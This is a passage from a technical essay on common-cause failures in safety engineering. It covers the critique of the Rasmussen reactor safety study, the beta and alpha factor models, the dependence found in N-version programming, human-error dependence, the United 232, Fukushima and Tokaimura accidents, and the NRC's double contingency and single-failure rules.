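No data supported using the square root. An ordinary average of the same two extremes gives about one in two million, which is 500 times higher than the team's estimate of one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They objected that the lower extreme was absurdly low and that there was no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The team's estimate depended mainly on a figure that assumed independence, although they had introduced the procedure because independence was in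 doubt.

### What the Lewis review accepted and rejected

The NRC set up the review in 1977, after Morris Udall, the chairman of a congressional committee, expressed misgivings about the study. The physicist Harold Lewis led a group of seven that included past critics and defenders of Rasmussen's work.

They judged the method sound, arguing that event trees and fault trees are an application of logic, so it makes no sense to call them fundamentally flawed. They also called the study the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available, and urged the NRC to use such methods more widely. They accepted expert estimates for individual steps, as long as the analysts labelled them clearly and the experts had experience of similar events.

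They were much more critical of the results. The stated uncertainty of a factor of five was too small, though they could not say what the right factor was. They gave several reasons:

- Some failure rates rested on a handful of observations.
- Rasmussen's team had no adequate way to quantify shared causes of failure.
- The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. Many of those reactors lacked an automatic pump shut-off that, in one of the two, had cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten.
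- The team had not carried some of the uncertainties, including those about the control rods, through to the final result.

They could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low, because nobody could weigh its errors against each other. The poor treatment of shared causes lowered the estimate, but the team's cautious assumptions raised it, as did giving operators little credit for improvising during an accident.

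NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent Congress a policy statement in which the commission accepted the findings, withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, and said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable. The commission still supported wider use of the method. It told its staff they could use the method to compare the importance of different accident sequences, but should not use it to estimate a subsystem's absolute failure probability without adequate data and either quantified uncertainties or a cautious analysis.

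Where data are poor, Lewis and colleagues advised analysts to use the trees to map the possible accidents, calculate bounds where they can, and state the limits of their knowledge. They saw no need to invent numbers for everything else. This advice applies directly to unquantified claims.

### Pathways missing from the list

Leaving out a pathway can only lower the calculated risk, so the total is a lower limit on the true risk if all the other figures are right. Because no list of pathways can be complete, Lewis and colleagues asked whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that the omissions were small. They counted an omission as significant if including it would at least double the overall risk.

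The study had met that standard for three years, since nobody had found a new sequence that important. Some members of the group concluded that unknown sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Others had, in the report's words, a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system well enough to be highly confident that the total was far below the limit set by experience. There had been no core melts in several hundred reactor-years, which put that limit at less than 100 times the study's estimate.

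The group also could not confirm that the sequences Rasmussen's team had deliberately left out were negligible in total. It had no particular reason to doubt this, but had not checked. The group said it was not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error contributed as little as the study concluded. Rasmussen's team had built trees only for sequences that looked reasonably probable in a normal analysis, and a shared cause could make an omitted sequence much more likely.

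The final study did not show that fire was an important way for an accident to start, even though a serious fire had occurred seven months before it appeared. On 22 March 1975, human error started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent. The builders had broken rules on keeping cables apart, which were meant to stop one fire from disabling both a system and its backup.

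### Comparison with operating experience

Lesser failures are more common than core melts, so they offer a partial test of such estimates. If an accident needs three independent failures at one in a hundred each, the first two will occur together about a hundred times for every accident. Engineers call such partial accidents precursors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how analysts use a plant's risk model to judge how serious a real event was. They mark the equipment that actually failed as failed in the model, then calculate how likely core damage was from there.

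Rasmussen's team estimated a one in 300 chance that the Browns Ferry fire would lead to a core melt. The largest American reactors had by then run for roughly 300 reactor-years, so one such fire implies about one core melt in 90,000 reactor-years. That is about a fifth of the total core-melt rate in the team's study, which had treated fire as a negligible cause.

The figure of one in 300 is itself doubtful. Seven of the plant's eleven pressure relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. The team assumed that these four could fail at random at any moment, and calculated a 63% chance that they would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues point out that the four valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and the air ran out. They say the team's reasoning would also give a car that has just gone 250 miles on a tank of petrol a 15% chance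 of going 500 miles on the next.

Another comparison involved the system that shuts a reactor down by inserting all its control rods. Operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany found during a test that this system did not work, which NRC staff counted as one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the system would fail about six of every 100,000 times a reactor needed it. That is four to five times the study's estimate, although a single event is weak evidence for a rate.

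Nuclear industry analysts disputed the direction of the study's error. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the contractor Science Applications, Inc. argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by more than a factor of four, but it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. A later article, *WASH-1400 (1981)*, cites an industry report that described the error bounds as perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly understated". The two sides agreed more about the error bars being too narrow than about whether the study had overestimated or underestimated the risk.

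In March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's policy statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. If the study's central estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years were correct, the chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years would be about 2.5%. At the top of the study's stated range, one per 4,000, it would be about 12%. The accident counts against the central estimate, but one accident is not enough to determine the true rate.

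The study's ranking of dangers proved more reliable. The study had identified small leaks, operating disturbances and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a disturbance led to a small leak through a relief valve that stuck open, and operators then cut back the emergency cooling.

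According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began using probabilistic risk assessment for safety after that accident. NASA had calculated a probability of mission success much earlier, and the result was unacceptably low. It gave up on such calculations and relied on qualitative methods until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

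## Shared causes in equipment, software and human action

The upper extreme in Rasmussen's control-rod estimate assumed that one in every hundred rod failures disables all the rods. Engineers now usually estimate that share separately, using evidence about it, and multiply the probability of a single failure by it. When one shared cause makes several parts or safeguards fail, the event is called a common-cause failure. In a system with good backups, such failures usually account for most of the joint probability.

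### The beta-factor model

Suppose a plant has two identical pumps, and each fails one time in 1,000 when needed. Sometimes a bearing breaks and only that pump stops. At other times a maintenance crew has put the wrong grease in both. The beta factor, β, is the share of a pump's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. If Q is the probability that a given pump fails for any reason, βQ is the probability of a shared failure and (1 − β)Q is the probability of a separate one. Both pumps fail if a shared cause strikes, or if each fails separately on the same occasion:

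P(both fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. The pumps fail together about 50 times in a million, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. The shared term makes up 98% of the total. *Beta Factor Model*, from the software company PTC, describes a version that omits the second term.

| Identical pumps, all of which must fail | Per million demands, if independent | Per million demands, with β = 5% |
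|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two | 1 | 50.9 |
| Three | 0.001 | 50.0 |
| Four | 0.000001 | 50.0 |

The second pump makes a total failure about 20 times less likely, and the third and fourth barely help. In this model, identical backups can reduce the probability of total failure by a factor of at most 1/β, no matter how many are added. To reduce it further, an engineer has to change what the pumps have in common, for example by buying the second one from another maker, putting it in another room, or having a different crew maintain it.

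The model also shows that once one pump has failed, the other fails with a probability of about 5%, not 0.1%. Verbal arguments tend to omit this conditional probability, which is needed to calculate the chance that both pumps fail. Calling both pumps "very reliable" describes only the 0.1% failure probability of each pump.

The answer is therefore about as uncertain as β. The two pumps fail together 11 times in a million if β is 1%, and 101 times if it is 10%. Engineers without data can estimate β by scoring the design on factors such as separation, diversity and maintenance. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a checklist for this. The estimate still depends on judgement, but a reviewer can see which judgements were made.

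### Alpha factors and the failure records behind them

The beta-factor model assumes that every shared cause disables the whole group. This is true by definition for two pumps, but a shared cause might disable only two or three of four pumps. Alpha factors allow for this, because each one is the share of failure events in which a given number of parts failed.

Suppose the records for groups of four pumps contain 200 failure events. One pump failed in 190 of them, two failed in six, three failed in two, and all four failed in two. The alpha factors are 95%, 3%, 1% and 1%. The 200 events involved 216 pump failures. If each pump fails one time in 1,000, the group averages 0.004 pump failures per demand, or about 0.0037 failure events. One per cent of these events disable all four pumps, so all four fail together 37 times per million demands.

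An analyst using the beta-factor model would set β at 12%, because 26 of the 216 pump failures had a shared cause, and would estimate 120 losses of all four pumps per million. That is more than three times too high, because most of the shared causes left at least one pump running. Alpha factors are also more useful when a plant needs two of its four pumps, because the analyst can add the events that disabled three pumps, which gives 74 per million. Both models are far closer to the records than an assumption of independence, which would put the probability of losing all four pumps at one in a trillion.

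*Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, describes the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted models of common-cause failure. Its data come largely from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. Laboratory staff search the failure reports of American nuclear plants for events with a shared cause and code what happened in each. The laboratory has updated the alpha factors periodically since the early 2000s, according to Ma's *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) covers data through 2020.

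Failures from shared causes are rare even across a whole industry. Analysts have tried to estimate separate factors for separate causes, such as design faults and maintenance errors, but this divides a small number of events into still smaller groups. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the American power industry, reports that many of the estimates have wide uncertainty and depend mainly on the analysts' starting assumptions, and that analysts also have to extrapolate from small groups of parts to larger ones.

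Estimates of the potential for common-cause failure can be too low or too high. The NRC has found that when a plant performs poorly, a higher potential for these failures often contributes substantially to the risk. According to NRC guidance on modelling them, uncertainties in the models can also lead analysts to overestimate that potential. The estimate depends heavily on which parts analysts group together. Two pumps of the same design in different buildings share only some causes of failure, so a model that groups them may treat them as more alike than they are.

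### The British limit on common-cause claims

In its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014, last revised January 2020), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says operators should generally claim a figure no lower than one such failure per 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the lowest figure that current data and methods could reasonably support for a simple system. For complex or novel systems, it may expect one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An operator with exceptionally good data can still argue for a lower figure.

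This kind of limit is the lowest joint probability that analysts may claim without special justification. The two pumps above, at 5 failures in 100,000, are within it. An operator who multiplied 0.001 by 0.001 would be claiming a probability ten times lower than the limit, and adding a third pump would make the claimed probability 10,000 times lower than the limit.

Testing could hardly justify such claims. An operator would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands. At one test a month, that would take about 25,000 years.

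ONR may remove the number from its principles. In July 2026 it opened a consultation on a shorter edition, and the draft principle on common-cause failure in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* contains no numerical limit. Instead, it requires operators to demonstrate diversity and physical separation, because the possibility of a common-cause failure limits reliability however many identical backups there are. ONR (2026) explains that the new edition separates key expectations from detailed guidance, so the figure could reappear in the guidance. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date for the final version. Without the number, inspectors would lose a quick way to recognise unsupportable claims, but an operator with a good argument would have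 more freedom to present it.

Both editions advise operators who need better reliability to add another, independent safety measure. Two measures that each fail once in 100,000 demands would fail together once in 10 billion if their failures were independent. The operator then has to justify assuming independence between the two measures instead of between the parts of one. The draft therefore mentions causes, such as a large fire or flood, that can affect several systems.

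### Twenty-seven programs for one task

A second pump helps because identical pumps seldom wear out at the same moment. Software fails because of mistakes in the program, not wear. An input that reaches a mistake in one copy makes an identical copy fail too, so the beta factor for identical copies is 100%. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* makes the same distinction between hardware wear and software design faults.

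N-version programming is meant to avoid this problem. Several people write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voting mechanism picks the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the chance that a majority fails together is tiny. Interest in the method has revived now that AI systems can write extra versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), though similar AI models may make similar mistakes.

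*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases, and each got a different set because a common set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them.

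Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases. On each case they compared 241 results with those of a reference program, which had already been tested on several million cases. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst was just under 1%.

However, two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. As in the calculation with the hidden shared factor, the gap widened as more programs failed together. Three or more failed on the same case 704 times, compared with less than one expected case under independence. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 cases, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them.

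The students made similar mistakes without contact with each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

Voting still reduced failures considerably. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of about 40 per million cases for a set of three programs, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

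### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, rejected these conclusions, as did several of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process, with no required development method and too little testing. Avizienis wrote that with proper discipline, programmers would have removed most of the faults beforehand. He and his colleagues cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

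Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had lower failure rates than those in any UCLA experiment that had published such rates. They also objected to counting identical faults. A voting mechanism compares outputs, so it matters whether programs fail on the same input. In their experiment, quite different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, had caused such failures. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics, John Kelly, had tested for it using 20 programs from four universities and a development method closely related to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence.

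The critics had a better case on the definition of failure. Mark Joseph argued that three programs giving three different wrong answers have not failed completely, because the system can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson answered that the purpose of voting is to keep the system working. Who is right depends on what the system is used for. In the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow the crew to land safely, so only matching errors are dangerous. In a system that has to keep running, any failure of the majority counts, whether or not the errors match.

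The argument was partly about wording. Avizienis had written that independent programming would assure a "low probability" of similar errors in two or more versions. Knight and Leveson pointed out that nobody can test this claim because he gave no number, whereas independence has an exact definition and an experiment can refute it. They recorded 1,255 coincident failures in a million cases, which someone could still have called a low probability.

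The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long, and Knight and Leveson did not know whether their result would extend to other problems. They advised against relying on the method where lives are at stake until more evidence was available, but did not call it useless. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.

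### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. If two programmers work separately, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The average over all inputs is:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

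The first term is the value expected under independence. The second measures how much difficulty varies from one input to another and is never negative. Two programs therefore fail independently on average only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are tricky, each program has a 7% chance of failing on each of those, and no program ever fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.07% of inputs, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Squaring that rate gives about one joint failure of two programs in two million inputs. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.07², or 49 in a million, which is 100 times higher. This happens even if the programmers had no contact and learned from different books, because the same inputs are tricky for every program.

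The same split applies to Knight and Leveson's counts. An average pair of their programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million. The squared mean accounts for about 0.5 of these, and the remaining 12.5 are an estimate of the variance of difficulty. The formula describes averages, however. A particular pair can fail together much more or less often, and some pairs in the experiment never failed together.

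If the difficulty lies in the problem itself, keeping programmers apart doesn't remove it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) developed a formal model of these coincident failures and concluded that minor differences in working conditions would do little to reduce them. More testing may not help much either. Knight and Leveson cite a comparison by Shimeall and Leveson that used eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that test designers may overlook the same cases as the programmers.

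Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can do better. Suppose one team uses method A and another uses method B, and let θA and θB be the difficulty of each input under the two methods. Then:

P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under method A are easy under method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose a program written by method A has a 7% chance of failing on each of the 1% of inputs that involve unusual angles, and a program written by method B has the same chance of failing on a different 1% that involve rounding. Each program still fails on 0.07% of inputs, but they never fail on the same one. If the two methods have half of their hard inputs in common, the joint failure rate is about 25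 in a million, which is half the rate for two programs written by the same method and 50 times the rate for independent programs.

A pair built by different methods is never more likely to fail together than the worse of the two same-method pairs, so using different methods is a reasonable bet even when nobody knows the covariance. To claim a particular joint probability, an author also needs evidence of which inputs are hard under each method, and can't infer this just because the methods differ.

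### Dependence between human errors

Operators and inspectors often back each other up, but their errors also have shared causes. Two people may read the same misleading gauge or follow the same faulty procedure. An inspector may also assume a trusted colleague has done the job properly.

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann gave a widely used set of formulas for this in a 1983 handbook written for the NRC. Their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five levels of dependence. Here N is the probability of the second error on its own, and the last two columns take 1% as the base rate for both errors:

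| Dependence | Probability of the second error, given the first | With N = 1% | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

Each formula for low, moderate or high dependence is a weighted average of N and 1. Low dependence means a one in 20 chance that the second error is certain to follow the first, and the ordinary error rate, N, otherwise. This is very close to the beta-factor model with β at 5%. With high dependence the chance is one in two, so the second person catches only about half of the first person's errors.

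Under high dependence, improving the second person's own performance makes little difference. If better training cuts N from 1% to 0.1%, the probability of the second error falls only from 50.5% to 50.05%. Reducing the dependence helps more, for example by having the inspector use a different gauge without seeing the first person's result. Moving from high to low dependence makes the joint error about eight times less likely.

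The analyst chooses the level of dependence by judging how close the actions are in time and place, whether they rely on the same information, and whether the same people perform them. The weights of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 are Swain and Guttmann's judgements, not measured frequencies. The formulas also leave out negative dependence, although an operator who has just noticed one mistake may take more care over the next step. For these reasons, a joint probability from THERP is only a rough estimate. Still, an analyst using the method must state a level of dependence, which a reviewer can then dispute.

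### Floors on joint human error

An accident sequence may involve four or five human errors, and multiplying their probabilities gives a very small number. Four errors at 1% each have a joint probability of one in 100 million if they are independent. The joint probability rises to about two in a million if each error has a low dependence on the one before it, and to about 1.3 in 1,000 if the dependence is high.

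The NRC's 2005 guide to good practice in human reliability analysis, NUREG-1792, therefore suggests that analysts should not normally put the joint probability of all the human errors in one sequence below about one in 100,000. The guide's reason is that analysts can hardly rule out causes that their models usually omit, such as an operator having a heart attack. EPRI's 2010 guidance gives minimum values as low as one in a million for sequences with very little dependence. The numbers in both documents are judgements, and nobody has observed enough such sequences to check them.

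The main argument for a floor is that very small products mostly reflect what the analyst left out. A model of a control room may cover training, time pressure and the quality of the procedures but omit illness, fraud or a mistake in the procedures. Each of these might be rare but still far more likely than one in 100 million. A floor also keeps a combination's probability above the cut-off, so the combination stays in the risk model where a reviewer can see it.

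A fixed floor can, however, distort the total. Suppose a plant's model has 2,000 cut sets, each combining a starting event that happens once in 100 years with several human errors. At a floor of one in 100,000, each cut set contributes one in 10 million a year, and together they contribute 200 per million years. For comparison, the small plant with two pumps had a total risk of 332 per million. If all 2,000 cut sets are at the floor because of the same few unmodelled causes, the analyst has counted those causes many times.

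A floor can also hide improvements. An operator who adds another inspection, or gives the crew a day to respond instead of an hour, gets no credit if the estimate was already at the floor. Analysts have a similar problem with software. A research report for ONR describes a lack of guidance on producing realistic software failure rates, without which software failures can artificially dominate a plant's calculated risk.

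On balance, a floor works better as a default than as a fixed rule. NUREG-1792 allows lower values that an analyst can justify, and ONR's current principles do the same for equipment. An analyst can also calculate the total with and without the floor. The exact value hardly matters unless the floor changes the decision. If it does, the safety case depends on a claim that several people will not fail together, and the author should defend that claim directly.

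### United 232 and Fukushima Daiichi

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 had three hydraulic systems to move its flight controls. Each had its own fluid and drew power from a different engine, and any one could keep the aircraft under control. The manufacturer, the airline and the US aviation regulator considered losing all three so unlikely that pilots needed no procedure for it.

On 19 July 1989, a large disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart in flight. The debris cut the lines of two hydraulic systems, and the break-up tore away engine-mounted parts of the third. With no working flight controls, the crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft crashed on landing, and 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

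The three hydraulic systems had separate fluid and power sources, but all of them ran through the tail, within reach of debris from one engine. In a fault tree, the loss of all hydraulics would sit above an AND gate with three inputs, and multiplying their separate failure rates would give a tiny probability. The tree also needed a minimal cut set with one member, the break-up of that engine's disk. Inspectors were supposed to prevent this by finding cracks, but they had missed a fatigue crack in the disk. After the accident, the manufacturer added a shut-off valve to keep fluid in one system if its lines in the tail broke.

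At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, a single earthquake led to the loss of both grid power and nearly all the backup generators. The earthquake, on 11 March 2011, cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, the tsunami it caused reached the plant at a height of about 14 metres, when the operator had planned for about 6 metres. Afterwards, only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators could still supply power, and three reactors melted down.

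In the small plant described earlier, the analyst multiplied the frequency of a grid failure by the probability that the diesel fails, 0.05. That is reasonable when a storm brings down a power line. But an offshore earthquake may both cut grid power and flood the generators, so the probability that the diesel fails given a grid failure can be close to 1. An analyst needs a separate event tree for the earthquake, just as the small plant needed one for the pipe break.

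The backup generators at Fukushima were diverse, but not completely. Many stood in basements and relied on seawater pumps for cooling. Two others, serving units 2 and 4, were air-cooled and stood at ground level in a different building. The flood did not disable these two, but it soaked the switchgear that carried their power, so they were useless. At units 1 and 2 the water also reached the batteries, and the operators lost their lights and most of their instruments. This made human error more likely just when the equipment had failed.

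The surviving generator was an air-cooled one at unit 6, where the ground was about 3 metres higher and the switchgear stayed dry. Operators ran a cable from it to unit 5, and both reactors shut down safely.

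## Safety rules that accept combined-failure claims without numbers

American factories that process uranium can satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) without calculating the probability of their worst accident. Their operators can instead argue in words that at least two unlikely things would have to go wrong together for it to happen. The NRC has guidance on what each word in such an argument means and what has to support it.

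### The double contingency principle

The accident here is criticality, a nuclear chain reaction that sustains itself outside a reactor. It releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby. Whether it can start depends on measurable factors such as the mass of uranium, its enrichment, the amount of water mixed with it and the shape of the container. Neutrons escape more easily from a narrow vessel, so a solution that is safe in a narrow column may be dangerous in a wide tank. Engineers call a safe shape a favourable geometry.

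ANSI/ANS-8.1, the American standard for criticality safety, recommends the double contingency principle, under which an accident should be possible only after at least two unlikely, independent and concurrent changes in process conditions. US regulations require new facilities to follow the principle, and many older ones have committed to it in their licences. The NRC's *Nuclear Criticality Safety Performance Requirements and Double Contingency Principle* (2005) explains how the agency's staff interpret the wording.

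A change is *unlikely* if it should happen rarely or never during the life of the facility. Analysts have to base this classification on features of the controls, such as safety margins and backups, not on judgement alone. If the change does happen, the NRC generally treats it as evidence of a design fault that the operator should correct. Experience can therefore show that the operator's claim was wrong, even though nobody stated a probability.

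Two changes are *independent* if neither causes the other or makes it more likely. A claim of independence fails if one credible event could produce both changes. Related actions by the same person, or with the same equipment, generally don't count as independent.

*Concurrent* changes don't have to start at the same moment. The effects of one only have to last until the other occurs, so the operator has to find and correct failures quickly. The NRC's *Use of Appendix A Risk Index Methodology* gives a formula for two independent failures of controls that have to work all the time:

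accidents per year = frequency of first failure × its duration in years × frequency of second failure

Suppose each control fails once in 50 years. If the first failure goes unnoticed for a year, this sequence causes an accident about once in 2,500 years. If an inspector finds and corrects it within a week, the sequence causes one about once in 130,000 years. The controls are equally reliable in both cases, so the claim that they won't fail together depends partly on how quickly inspectors find and correct the first failure.

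The analyst must also show that the process stays below criticality, with a margin, after either change alone. This usually takes a calculation, using methods that physicists have checked against experiments. The argument therefore contains numbers, and only the estimate of how often the controls fail is given in words.

One method that DOE, the US Department of Energy, suggests for its own sites is to list the independent unlikely events, at least two of which must occur before an accident. Counting controls isn't enough. A thick steel vessel of favourable geometry may need no second control if nothing credible could make it leak or change its shape, while two controls may still leave some pathway open. Some of the NRC's examples show where it draws the line:

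| Arrangement | NRC's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow column might leak, but into a basin that is also a safe shape, in an area where staff are always present | Accepted | The leak is harmless by itself, and someone would notice it |
| Two workers each take a sample before solution goes into a wide tank | Rejected | The samples are hard to make fully independent |
| The same, with two methods of analysis, a supervisor's key and a detector that closes a valve | Accepted | Several further checks back up the samples |
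| One worker loads a container, and two loading errors in a row could cause an accident | Rejected | The same person can repeat the mistake |
| Containers must be 24 inches apart, and a few of them at 23 inches would be critical | Rejected | The margin is too small |
| Containers must be 24 inches apart, and an accident would take a huge heap of them surrounded by water | Accepted | The margin is very large |
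| A pump should break down before too much uranium collects in its oil | Rejected | Nobody has seen a pump fail in this way |

### "Unlikely" and "highly unlikely" in American rules

Double contingency is one way to meet a broader rule, section 70.61 of the federal nuclear regulations (*Performance requirements* in the eCFR, the government's online edition). The rule divides accidents by severity. If an accident could give a worker a 1-sievert radiation dose, the operator must either make it "highly unlikely" or reduce its consequences. For less severe accidents, such as those that could give a worker 0.25 sieverts, "unlikely" is enough.

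Under the regulations, each applicant defines these terms, in words or in numbers. The NRC accepts a verbal definition if it uses objective criteria that different reviewers would apply with the same result, and if it reliably separates highly unlikely accidents from merely unlikely ones. One acceptable definition of "highly unlikely" is a system of controls with double contingency protection, in which each relevant quality, such as margin, independence or regular inspection, is "present to an appropriate degree". Reviewers can look for these qualities in the plant, so they don't have to guess a percentage as readers did in the studies of verbal probability. But they can still disagree about what degree is appropriate.

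The NRC notes that "unlikely" means something different in the double contingency principle than in the rule for less severe accidents. When the agency was drafting the rule, industry representatives asked it not to attach numerical likelihoods to double contingency. In response, it wrote a separate criticality requirement that operators must keep every process subcritical in normal and credible abnormal conditions. Operators don't have to count several independent failures of safety controls among those conditions, so the guidance contains a joint-probability claim.

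Operators who prefer numbers can use an index. The NRC version defines "unlikely" as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 a year, and "highly unlikely" as anything less. Analysts give each failure a score, so that a chance of one in 100 scores −2, and add the scores along a sequence. Adding scores is the same as multiplying probabilities, so analysts have to adjust for dependent failures. The NRC warns users not to confuse a probability with a frequency. For example, a worker who forgets to take a sample one time in 100 will forget about once a year if there are 100 transfers a year.

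A sequence needs a total of −5 to count as highly unlikely. The NRC says operators can rarely justify scores of −4 or −5 for a single event, so they usually need a combination of events. The limits apply to each sequence separately, so a plant with 1,000 sequences, each just under one in 100,000 a year, could have an accident probability of nearly 1% a year and still comply.

According to the NRC's *NMSS-0021*, inspectors found that plants enriching uranium had counted "unlikely events" as one of their two contingencies without any controls to make them unlikely. The Portsmouth plant in Ohio, for example, counted the failure of a bank of evaporators, although the evaporators had a record of failing. The NRC argued that few events are inherently unlikely, apart from external ones such as earthquakes and floods. The rest are unlikely because of particular equipment and procedures, and an operator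 who hasn't identified these can't be sure of maintaining them.

### The Tokaimura accident

The NRC also lets American analysts exclude some accidents as "not credible", for example if the accident would take many unlikely human actions or errors "for which there is no reason or motive". On 30 September 1999, three workers at a plant in Tokaimura, Japan, carried out a dangerous series of actions for the ordinary reason that they wanted to get the job done faster.

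The plant's owner, JCO, was preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor. Its licence limited each batch to 2.4 kg of uranium and required workers to use narrow columns, whose shape helps prevent a chain reaction. A chain reaction could start only if workers broke both rules by putting too much uranium in a wide tank.

*Criticality Accident at Fuel Fabrication Plant*, a training text, identifies two departures from the licensed procedure. JCO itself instructed workers to dissolve the uranium in 10-litre steel buckets instead of the proper vessel. Much more seriously, the workers then poured the solution into a wide precipitation tank, which was easier to use and had a stirrer. The seventh batch brought the total to more than 16 kg and started a chain reaction that continued on and off for about 20 hours. Two of the workers died, and the World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality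 Accident 1999* reports that 119 people received more than 1 millisievert.

Mixing all the batches in that tank broke the mass limit and removed the safe geometry at the same time. The workers had little understanding of criticality, so they saw no reason to respect either limit. A fault tree with these two conditions under an AND gate would have needed to include the choice of a shortcut as a common cause of both.

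The NRC accepts some procedural limits because workers would have to exceed them several times over to cause an accident, which is hard to do unintentionally. A large margin did not help at JCO, where workers deliberately exceeded their limit about sevenfold and thought it was safe.

Japanese regulators had licensed the plant on the basis that a criticality accident there was not credible, and JCO had no plan for stopping one. The NRC (2000) reviewed the accident and agreed with the Japanese government that the root causes included inadequate regulatory oversight, poor safety culture and poor training. JCO had used the buckets for years, so an inspector who watched the work could have discovered that it no longer matched the licence.

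The Tokaimura accident is stronger evidence against the way JCO and its regulators applied the idea of separate protections than against double contingency itself. The same people controlled both the mass and the choice of vessel, and under the NRC's later guidance those controls would generally not be independent enough.

### The single-failure criterion for reactors

Designers of American power reactors have to meet a similar requirement, the single-failure criterion. The safety system that responds to a starting event, such as a broken pipe, must still do its job after the worst failure of any one of its components. If one occurrence disables several components, that counts as a single failure, so designers can't treat two pumps as separate when one fire would stop both.

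The criterion rests on an unquantified claim that a starting event and two separate failures will not occur together often enough to matter. The criterion is easy to check and needs no failure data, but it treats rare and common failures alike. Suppose a plant needs one safety system once in 1,000 years, and that system has two pumps that each fail once in 100 demands. The plant needs another system once in 10 years, and that system has two diesel generators that each fail once in 20 demands. Both systems meet the criterion. Even if the failures are independent, the plant would need the generators and find that both fail once in 4,000 years, compared with once in 10 million years for the pumps.

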